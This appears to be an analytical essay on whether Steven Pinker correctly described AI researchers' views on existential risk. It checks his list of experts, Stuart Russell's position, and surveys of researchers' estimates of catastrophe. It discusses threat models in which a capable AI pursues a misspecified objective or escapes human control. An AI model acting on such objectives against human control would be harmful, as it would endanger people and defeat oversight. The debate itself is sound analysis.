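# Steven Pinker's claims about what AI researchers believe about existential risk, and the replies

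## What did Pinker say AI researchers believe?

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who writes popular books about language, violence and human progress. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that life has been getting better for most people, and he gave a chapter, "Existential Threats", to the objection that some disaster may soon end this progress. He considered whether artificial intelligence could cause such a disaster and did not believe it would. Besides giving his own reasons, he wrote that the smart people "who aren't losing sleep" over AI include most experts in artificial intelligence and most experts in human intelligence.

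That sentence started an argument about what AI researchers believe, which is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Émile Torres (who then published as Phil Torres), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and others replied that Pinker had misdescribed both particular researchers and the general opinion among them. This dispute is easier to settle than most disputes about the future of AI, because what a profession believes can be checked, at least roughly.

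The sentence gets much of its force from its context. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, a spring 2018 adaptation of the book, it comes straight after mentions of Elon Musk, who had called AI "more dangerous than nukes", and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that it could end the human race. Musk ran a company that made self-driving cars, and Hawking was a physicist. The order gives readers the impression that the fear comes from famous outsiders rather than from people who know the technology.

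An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mass unemployment would not qualify. People who fear such a catastrophe from AI usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, or superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Pinker used "AGI" differently. In the Popular Science version, he linked the term to an image of "God-like omniscience and omnipotence" and found the concept "barely coherent". This difference matters when counting how many researchers agree with him, because a researcher can agree that no machine will ever be omniscient and still expect, and fear, a machine that does most of what people do.

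Pinker makes two main objections to the danger itself. The first is that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something, so a machine would not want to dominate people merely because it was clever. Humans have that desire because of natural selection. The second is that a system brilliant enough to rewire brains, or to turn the universe into paper clips, would not be so stupid as to misread what its makers had asked for. Neither objection depends on how many researchers accept it. The sentence about experts is separate support for his case and needs its own evidence.

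### The endnote and the letter

Pinker put that evidence in an endnote. Torres (2019) quoted two fragments of it in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, a hostile article for the magazine Salon. According to Torres, Pinker counted Russell among the "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI could bring about "an existential catastrophe", though Russell is one of the best-known people warning of one. Torres joined the two fragments, so we can't tell from the quotation whether Pinker's words about catastrophe referred to his list of experts or to something next to it.

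A few days later Pinker answered in a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who had asked him about the article and then published the reply. Pinker wrote that the existential threat from AI is "completely hypothetical, and dismissed by most AI researchers". He added that the book contains a list and the results of a survey, but he did not name the survey or repeat its figure in the letter.

Pinker's claim about what most AI researchers believe depends almost entirely on the survey, because a list of doubters can't show what a majority thinks. Either side could compile an accurate list of a dozen eminent people who agree with it. A list of doubters does show that doubt is respectable among people who know the technology, which was worth showing in 2018, when a newspaper reader might have heard only from Musk and Hawking. Even the survey shows what most researchers believe only if the people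 who answered it resemble those who didn't.

In the letter, Pinker also responds to Torres's report that some scholars of AI risk were speaking of "AI denialism", on the model of climate denialism. Pinker considered this a rhetorical trick. He replied that climate change is real and that 97% of climate scientists accept it, whereas most AI researchers dismiss the threat from AI.

Pinker has the stronger argument about the word "denialism". The charge makes sense only where the evidence is overwhelming and the relevant scientists agree, and AI researchers had not agreed that their work might end in catastrophe. That doesn't mean they agreed it was safe. Pinker gave no figure comparable to the 97 percent figure for climate scientists to show that AI experts doubt the danger about as firmly as climate scientists accept warming, though readers could easily infer this from his comparison.

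A climate scientist who reports that the planet has warmed is relying on measurements, while an AI researcher who predicts that superintelligence will be harmless, or disastrous, is forecasting the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. Skill at building present systems may not help much with that.

Pinker also complained in the letter that Torres had no answer to his arguments, only appeals to the authority of people Torres agreed with, yet a few lines later he himself appealed to most AI researchers. His complaint has some basis, since Torres does rely on Russell, the risk researcher Seth Baum and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But neither writer could easily have avoided citing authorities, because neither works in AI and most of their readers don't either.

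Pinker has some background in AI. His January 2019 essay for *Quillette*, *Enlightenment Wars*, mentions analyses of neural networks that he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus developed in the 1990s. But he wrote the book for the public, and general readers have no good way to judge for themselves how a future machine would interpret its instructions. A remark about "most experts" lets them skip the question, and it may reassure even those who find Pinker's objections weak or cannot follow them. If the remark is wrong, Pinker has misled those readers on a point where they had to take his word.

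Pinker got at least one fact about the field wrong. He wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an AGI. Torres replied that there were at least 45, one of them at Pinker's own university. This mistake was about what AI researchers were doing, not what they believed, but someone who made it may not be a reliable guide to their beliefs.

### What "not losing sleep" could mean

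Pinker's phrase about losing no sleep, together with the stronger word "dismissed" in his letter, conflates at least three claims: that most AI researchers do not worry about an existential catastrophe, that most think the danger is nil, and that most think it is not worth working on now. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A structural engineer in Tokyo, for example, may sleep well and still think that a severe earthquake is likely and that buildings have to be ready for it.

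The most natural reading of the 2018 sentence is that most researchers do not feel worried, which could be tested by asking a representative sample of them how concerned they are. This is probably also the easiest version of the claim to establish, because people can be unworried for many reasons, such as thinking the danger is far off, thinking someone else has it under control, or being busy. For the same reason, the public learns the least from it.

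To show that most researchers think the danger is nil, a survey would have to ask them for a probability, or at least offer "no chance" as an answer, and most would have to choose something at or very near zero. Silence isn't enough, because a researcher who has never mentioned the subject may never have thought about it. A small but real probability isn't enough either. The research group AI Impacts later asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of those who answered gave 5% or more, though it objected to how the group had framed the question. Researchers who give such answers may not be worried, but their answers are inconsistent with the view that most researchers put the danger at nil.

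Whether the problem is worth working on now is a matter of priorities, and is best asked as whether the field should put more or less effort into it than it does. People who think catastrophe more likely won't necessarily want more work on it. Suppose one researcher puts the chance at 5% but thinks that the machines in question are fifty years away, and so unlike present ones that work on the danger now would be wasted. Her colleague comes close to dismissing the danger, putting the chance at one in a thousand, but would like a few dozen people to study it anyway because the loss would be so great. Neither is losing sleep, so Pinker could count both in support of his claim that experts aren't. But he could count only the colleague as dismissing the danger, and only the first researcher as thinking that work on it now isn't worthwhile.

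The wording of Pinker's 2018 book fits the claim about worry. His 2019 letter moved somewhat closer to the claim that there is no danger, since dismissing a threat normally means judging that it isn't real. A survey that supports what he wrote in the book might therefore not support what he wrote in the letter.

A poll's results also depend on which researchers are asked. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation from late 2023, the podcaster Joseph Walker cited an estimate by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the world has roughly 300 researchers in AI or machine learning for every one who works on the safety of AGI. If that is roughly right, nearly all the answers in a poll of the whole field would come from people who have spent their careers on other problems. Polling only the safety specialists would skew the result the other way, because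 people who think a danger is imaginary seldom choose to study it.

### What he has said since

The Quillette essay came out twelve days before Torres's article. In it Pinker restated his view that AI will neither subjugate people nor wipe them out by accident. For expert support he relied chiefly on Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who had scoffed at "fears of things that are not going to happen". Pinker also wrote that "many AI experts" believed deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) had hit a wall and that further progress would need new kinds of algorithm. That belief bears on how soon AGI might come, and someone could hold it without thinking AGI would be safe.

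Pinker repeated the remark about sleep, this time in the first person, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He wrote "I lose no sleep" over advances in the internet, video or artificial intelligence, but he was discussing government surveillance at that point, not extinction. On an AI takeover, he repeated both of his objections and added, as his own judgement, that the fears "strike me as chimerical".

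In late 2023, Walker objected to Pinker that we should worry about the most reckless or incompetent builder rather than the typical one, and that a race to AGI rewards whoever cuts corners on safety. Pinker answered that the more sophisticated a system is, the more people it takes to build it, and the more those people are subject to the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions. He allowed that a malevolent person might use AI to engineer a virus, and said that nobody knows whether the defenders would win. But he said that the story of an AI that eliminates cancer by exterminating humanity "does not keep me up at night", and that the world has more pressing problems.

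Pinker still used the idiom in that conversation, but his answers about AI made no claim about what most researchers think. This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about them, since it was only one conversation and Walker had not asked him about their opinions. He did say that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher, because a system that harms people is failing at its job, and he saw no need for some people to build AI while others worry about safety. In written remarks from the same year, he also doubted that brilliant people should give their careers to a hypothetical threat when the world already has hard problems. This is close to the claim that the danger is not worth working on now, but here he gave it as his own opinion and did not attribute it to experts.

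Walker also asked whether it makes sense to put a number on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Pinker defended attaching numbers to beliefs in general, as a discipline against sloppy thinking, but he granted that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" it may come down to "picking numbers at random". He left open whether AI catastrophe is such a case. If it is, surveys of researchers' estimates are poor evidence, so a high average would be no reason for alarm and a low one would not support the reassurance that Pinker offered his readers in 2018.

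## Did Pinker describe the researchers he named correctly?

The names on Pinker's list are easier to check than his claim about a majority, because eminent researchers have usually published their views. Stuart Russell is the most important case because, unlike Musk or Hawking, he can't be dismissed as an outsider. He and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

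Pinker described Russell's view incorrectly. Russell told Torres by email that he had "seen this" and agreed that "it's an incorrect characterization". Russell's concerns were public and easy to find by 2018. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter asking researchers to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and not merely more powerful, and he was the first to sign it. That April, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that the most convincing argument for worry was that people might give an extremely capable machine a goal that wasn't quite right. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he rejected the reply that people could simply switch such machines off.

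Pinker defended the listing in the letter that Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He granted that Russell worries about "poorly designed" systems, but pointed out that in the same article Russell had said "there are reasons for optimism" and given five. Pinker saw these as reasons why the fears were "ill-conceived in the first place".

The words do appear in a short essay that Russell wrote for the website Edge. He argues there that AI researchers have become good at building machines that pursue goals but have neglected whether the goals are good. If the machines become more capable than people, he writes, the result could be "species-ending problems". He recommends research on the question, says he doesn't think it will be easy, and only then gives reasons for optimism. He writes that people have left plenty of data about what they do and what they think of it, that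 machines can share what they learn about human values, and that companies can make money by solving the problem. He adds that the problem doesn't seem harder than learning how the rest of the world works, and that a cautious machine that starts out unsure of what people want could ask them before doing anything serious.

Those are reasons for thinking that researchers can solve the problem, in an essay that asks them to work on it. Someone can expect a solution and still believe that the danger is real. Russell made the same distinction in Time's *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, where he was "optimistic that we will make progress". In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, he followed his "reasons for optimism" with "reasons for pessimism", the first being that humans are nasty and irrational.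 Pinker could conclude from Russell's five reasons that there was never much to fear, but Russell didn't draw that conclusion. Coyne thought that the quarrel over AI came down to differences of opinion and not misleading claims, which is fair about the danger itself but not about what Russell believes.

### Borrowed sentences

Pinker's other defence was that the lines he had borrowed were "apt sayings, not empirical summaries or even attributions of positions". He was responding to a different complaint, which Torres had made in 2018 in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres had gone through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence and objected to Pinker's use of a remark by Eric Zencey about the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey, a political economist whom Pinker had called an engineer, told Torres that the quotation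 was "accurate but taken completely out of context", because he did think an ecological apocalypse was possible.

Pinker has a decent answer on Zencey. A person can find doom seductive and also think it's coming, and Pinker used the remark only to show that doom is seductive. But this defence does not help with his listing Russell as a sceptic, because a list of sceptics only says what people believe.

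Russell's remark about bridges is a harder case. He said that nobody in civil engineering talks about building bridges that don't fall down: "They just call ..." Pinker took this to mean that an AI which avoids idiotic behaviour "is just AI", not AI with extra safeguards. He repeated the remark to Russell in a June 2020 conversation, which the institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits...* (2020). Pinker said the remark came from an interview, but didn't name it. It may have been *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), in the journal Science. If so, he found the remark under an introduction that presented Russell as an expert at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, working on "risks that could lead to human extinction".

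Russell probably meant the remark as a reproach to his own field. Keeping the bridge up is part of a civil engineer's job, but in the Edge essay Russell complains that AI researchers treat a badly chosen goal as somebody else's fault. He asks for "a change in the goals of AI" so that good behaviour becomes part of what the field is trying to build. Pinker quoted him as though AI had already made that change. In 2020 Russell did not object to the quotation but disputed what Pinker concluded from it. When Pinker said that engineers would naturally test a system before giving it control over anything, Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and had still missed a flaw in the multiplication circuitry.

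Torres thought the wrong name was part of a pattern, and the 2018 critique gives an example unrelated to AI. Pinker had dismissed the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, as barely more serious than a street prophet's sign. He cited a New York Times article. Torres found that, according to the article, much of the alarm was overblown, but some concerns were legitimate, and the repair work later helped the financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pinker kept only the part about overblown alarm. He treated Russell in much the same way, keeping the optimism and leaving out the species-ending problems.

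Olle Häggström went further in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), calling the 2018 critique "crushing" and recommending the Salon article to anyone who still thought Pinker "an honest and trustworthy scholar". He makes clear that he isn't a neutral judge, because he and Torres had written a paper together and Torres had been a guest in a research programme that he helped to organise. He also adds some evidence from a panel in Brussels in October 2017, where he explained the difference between a machine's final goals and the things it would seek as a means to them. Minutes later, he writes, Pinker made a mistake that the explanation should have prevented.

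That suggests Pinker wasn't listening closely to the other side. Carelessness is enough to explain the listing, so it doesn't show that he was dishonest. Still, he defended the listing when he had a chance to correct it. The only scholarly error he said he had corrected, after Torres pointed it out, was the spelling of "Centre" in "Centre for the Study of Existential Risk", which Russell had joined in 2014.

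### The culture of safety

Russell also objected to an argument Pinker had made about engineers in general. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker expected "plenty of time for feedback" as AI advanced, with humans "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Elsewhere he credited the "culture of safety in advanced societies" with controlling such dangers.

Russell replied in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that this advanced culture of safety had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. He argued that when such a culture does work, it is because people point out how things could go wrong and then look for ways to prevent it.

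He traced the failure to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Any list of what people want will leave something out, and adding more goals reduces the omissions but doesn't eliminate them. His example in 2020 was the colour of the sky, which nobody would think to include because nobody is proposing to change it. A machine that is very good at optimising will tend to push whatever was left out to an extreme if that helps it do better on the listed goals.

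Russell is right about the culture of safety. If aircraft are safe because engineers worry about crashes, then the safety of aircraft is no reason for engineers to stop worrying. But he overstated Pinker's position when he wrote that Pinker thought it inappropriate to call attention to the risks of AI. In their conversation, Pinker said he favoured testing systems and trying to anticipate their failures. He objected to the word "existential", and to scenarios such as an AI that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer, which he didn't regard as ordinary engineering. The two men also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thought exaggerated fear had deprived countries of a useful technology, while Russell blamed accidents, which he thought happened because the industry paid too little attention to the risks.

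If Pinker is relying on engineers to notice the dangers, he is in an awkward position, because Russell is one of those engineers and thinks he has noticed one.

### What Russell expected to happen

It would be just as wrong to list Russell among people who expect doom. Speaking in what he called "forecast mode" in 2020, he said he didn't find it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He thought people would probably get early warnings. If they then couldn't work out how to prevent a disaster, they would probably restrict further development very strongly, or else they would find a way to make the technology provably safe. He also expected superintelligence later than most of his colleagues, who tended to say the middle of the century. He was reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the end of the century.

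Russell's forecast is closer to Pinker's than one would guess from their quarrel. Russell said that both of them thought tomorrow's weather would probably be sunny, and that they disagreed "on how to make sure that it's sunny". But his forecast depends on people working on the problem. Early warnings are useless unless somebody understands them, and he compared the hope of solving the problem without mentioning it to the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

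So "sceptic" fits Russell badly, because he thinks the danger is real and that making AI safe will take hard research. "Worried" also fits him badly if it means he expected the worst. He gave no probability, and "not particularly plausible" could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten. His view may also have changed since the 2020 forecast. He has told the World Economic Forum that it is "completely irresponsible" to go ahead with AGI without knowing how to keep power over it, and according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) he regards AGI as an existential threat.

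In the same conversation, Russell quoted a letter from a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society: "Five years ago, everyone thought Stuart was nuts, but Stuart was right." The letter is from one unnamed colleague, quoted by the person it praises, and "everyone" can't be literally true. But it gives Pinker some support, since it suggests that many senior researchers dismissed Russell's concerns in about 2015, when Pinker was forming his impression of the field. It also suggests that at least one of them later came to agree with Russell.

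### Rival lists

The best-known sceptics have different reasons for doubt. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team, thinks the danger is too remote to worry about. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, attributed the fear to ignorance and complained that people who hold it overlook benefits such as safer cars. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Rodney Brooks denied that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals humans had set it, yet fail to understand that it was causing them problems.

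Pinker described Brooks correctly. But Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) reports that Brooks has also argued that people will see existential dangers coming, which is close to what Russell expects. Brooks takes this as a reason to relax, while Russell takes it as a reason to start preparing.

Russell recounts an argument he had with LeCun on Facebook. LeCun said that only a very stupid person would give a powerful machine the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell offered maximising clicks as an example. LeCun replied that Facebook had given that up years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said that it was the incorrect objective. Russell tells this as a victory, but the story partly supports both men. Facebook did deploy the wrong objective to a vast number of people, but it also noticed and changed it, which is how LeCun and Pinker expect such mistakes to end. The real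 disagreement is whether people would get the same second chance with a far more capable system.

In his 2019 article, Russell cites Alan Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the statistician I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, against the sceptics. All four died before Pinker's book came out, so their names are no evidence of what researchers thought in 2018. The passage Russell quotes from Turing is also more about humiliation than extinction. Turing wrote that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power, they should "feel greatly humbled".

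The blogger Scott Alexander made a more useful list in 2015, in *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, because most of the people on it were alive and working. Besides Russell, he named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. Alexander also noticed that the two camps recommended much the same thing, which was not to panic and to have some capable people start on the problem.

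Alexander's list refutes the claim that no serious researcher worries, just as Brooks and LeCun refute the claim that everyone who understands AI is afraid of it. These refutations are useful because people do make such claims. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the journal Nature for dismissing concerns like Russell's as fearmongering, when "some (though by no means all)" of the field's leading scientists share them. But neither Alexander's list nor Pinker's can show what most researchers think. Fifty eminent names would be easy to find whether one researcher in twenty was worried or nearly all of them were.

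### Changes of mind since 2023

The most prominent researchers to change sides since Pinker wrote are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both publicly stated their concern in 2023. That January, the editors of Asterisk, a magazine then preparing an issue on AI, had thought their main task would be to get anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers" to take the subject seriously, but a few months later they no longer thought so.

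In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Norvig, Russell's co-author, signed too, as did Andrew Barto, who developed much of reinforcement learning with Sutton, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Their signatures showed that the worry was not confined to outsiders. But the statement gives no probability, so a researcher who thought extinction quite unlikely, as Russell did in 2020, could consistently sign it. The signatures are therefore better evidence that the signers considered the risk a priority than of how likely they thought extinction was.

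Bengio has since become more insistent. In October 2026 he published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Some of the staff he was addressing are alarmed too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. Hubinger chose to work on the danger, so his estimate is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. But it does show that someone can be calm about present systems and frightened of later ones, a combination that doesn't fit in a two-column list.

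LeCun didn't follow his fellow prizewinners. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." The three had won the prize for the same line of work, but by then they were split two to one. Before 2023, a reader could easily have thought all three agreed with Pinker.

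## What do surveys of AI researchers show about catastrophe?

Three prizewinners are a poor sample of a field with many thousands of members. Surveys provide better samples, and two surveys of AI researchers had included questions about catastrophe before Pinker's book came out.

Müller and Bostrom ran the earlier survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, meaning a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Each respondent then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives each group's average probability for the two worst outcomes.

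| Group | Replies / invited | Response rate | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 / 88 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 / 111 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 / 250 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 / 549 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

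The overall average of 18% is a poor guide to opinion in the field. More than two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and people who travel to a conference on AGI usually already take the idea seriously. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors are closer to what a newspaper reader would understand by "AI experts". Their averages were 6% and 8% respectively, and the most-cited authors gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 60%.

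### What an average of 8% means

That 8% is the average probability given by the 29 people who replied, not the share of leading researchers who expect a catastrophe. All 29 could have answered 8%, in which case every one of them saw some danger but none expected a catastrophe. Or two could have been certain of catastrophe while the other 27 answered about 1%, in which case nearly everyone thought it very unlikely.

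An average of 8% means that at most four of the 29 respondents can have thought catastrophe more likely than not, because five would have pushed the average above 8% even if everyone else had answered zero. But the average doesn't show whether most of the group dismissed the danger. A median would have helped, but Müller and Bostrom gave only means for this forecast, though they gave medians for their others.

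Pinker did not make this mistake in his letter to Coyne, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), which gives no survey figure. Nor did Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe when they used Müller and Bostrom's results in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a reply to Oren Etzioni. They counted respondents, and wrote that more than half of the most-cited ones saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

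Dafoe and Russell's count couldn't be worked out from the published averages, but Müller and Bostrom had put the raw answers online. The count combines "on balance bad" with catastrophe, which are very different outcomes. Mass unemployment and worse government could make AI bad on balance without causing human extinction. Fifteen people, a bare majority of the 29, could each have given 15% to "on balance bad" and nothing to catastrophe, and Dafoe and Russell would have counted them all. Their figure suggests that many leading researchers thought advanced AI might well turn out badly, but it doesn't show that half of them were worried about existential risk, as a reader would expect from the article's title.

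### The 2016 survey

A survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017), covered a better cross-section of the field. It went to all the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The blog Slate Star Codex remarked that this survey, unlike the earlier one, "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences".

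Grace and her colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines would exist, respondents gave median probabilities of 5% to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome, 10% to a bad one, 25% to a good one and 20% to an extremely good one.

Respondents also read part of Russell's argument and said whether they thought it described an important problem. The excerpt came from the same Edge essay in which Pinker had found reasons for optimism. Eleven percent said it wasn't a real problem, and 19% said it wasn't an important one. The rest called it moderately important (31%), important (34%) or among the most important in the field (5%).

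This is the closest thing to a direct test of Pinker's word "dismissed", and 30% is well short of "most". But a researcher can take Russell's point about badly chosen goals seriously as an engineering problem without thinking it will end in extinction.

Opinion had long been divided. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie described in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine takeover thought the risk "negligible", and most of the others thought it "substantial".

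On AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* page, the survey's organisers called it "worthy of special note" that scientists gave their own project a median 5% chance of something near extinction, but added that this could be "misuse of small probabilities".

### From 2022 to the newest survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023. For the 2023 survey, it invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and offered them $50 each, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compare the two years' results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Besides the old question about outcomes, they asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using different wordings for different people.

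| What respondents estimated | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

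The share of surveyed researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. On the three direct questions in the 2023 survey, the share was between 41% and 51%.

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, compared every individual answer from 2022 with those from 2016 and noticed a "new big black bar of doom" at the pessimistic end. The median had stayed at 5%, but the 2022 mean was 14%. A newspaper could have accurately reported either figure, and readers would have formed rather different ideas of the field depending on which it chose.

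The 2023 answers partly support Pinker. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. When Grace and her colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But other answers make it hard to describe the field as dismissing the threat. An extremely bad outcome got at least a 5% chance from 58% of respondents, including nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely. The share who chose one of the top two ratings for the importance of Russell's problem also rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023.

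The newest large survey better supports Pinker's original sentence about sleep. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses they had collected in June and July 2024. Only about 3% of those who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

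Only 3% of these researchers had extinction as their main worry, which is roughly what one would expect if Pinker was right that most of them weren't very worried about it. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, since they had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). They did not ask for probabilities, so their survey has no median or mean to compare with the earlier ones. AI Impacts ran another round of its own survey in 2024, and in October 2025 *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the results as "coming soon".

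### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not take part in its survey. A majority of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, but that majority was less than a tenth of the researchers invited.

Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for such a long list of invitations, and that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it, so campaigners probably didn't produce the median.

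Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. She suggested to Scientific American that busy senior people would be less likely to reply, and she was right. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and researchers in industry were 61% as likely. The low response rate from industry probably didn't distort the overall median much, because respondents in industry and in universities both gave a median answer of 5%.

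This objection is harder to answer for Müller and Bostrom's survey. They told the people they invited that the answers would be used in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have put off those who thought the subject silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. They compared only when these three expected high-level machine intelligence, so the exercise doesn't indicate what the other non-respondents thought about catastrophe.

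### What the wording does

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some required respondents to assume a machine that could outperform people at everything, which not all researchers expect anyone to build.

The second complaint is easier to answer, because the direct questions about extinction didn't include that assumption and the median answers to them were no lower. Grace also points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

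The survey's own results, though, support Dietterich on framing. Extinction through human loss of control over AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the broader question, and the same gap had appeared in 2022. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so no individual contradicted himself. Describing how the disaster might happen seems to have made it feel more likely. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey didn't specify a mechanism for extinction, but a more specific question might have produced even higher estimates.

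Grace and colleagues cite a worse case, in which Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers that differed by a factor of almost a million. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and her colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce this effect, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by giving their own respondents such examples.

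The exact figure of 5% is therefore unreliable. If people who have hardly thought about the subject also answer 5%, it may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", rather than a considered judgement that the chance is one in twenty.

Critics also distrust the organisers. Bostrom was writing a book on the danger, and AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of slanting the results, but people who are interested in extinction will naturally ask about it. O'Donovan and colleagues make this criticism of AI Impacts, though they have leanings of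 their own. They present their 3% as "a corrective" to the attention that AI safety researchers give to speculative, long-term risks.

### Whether AI researchers are experts on the danger

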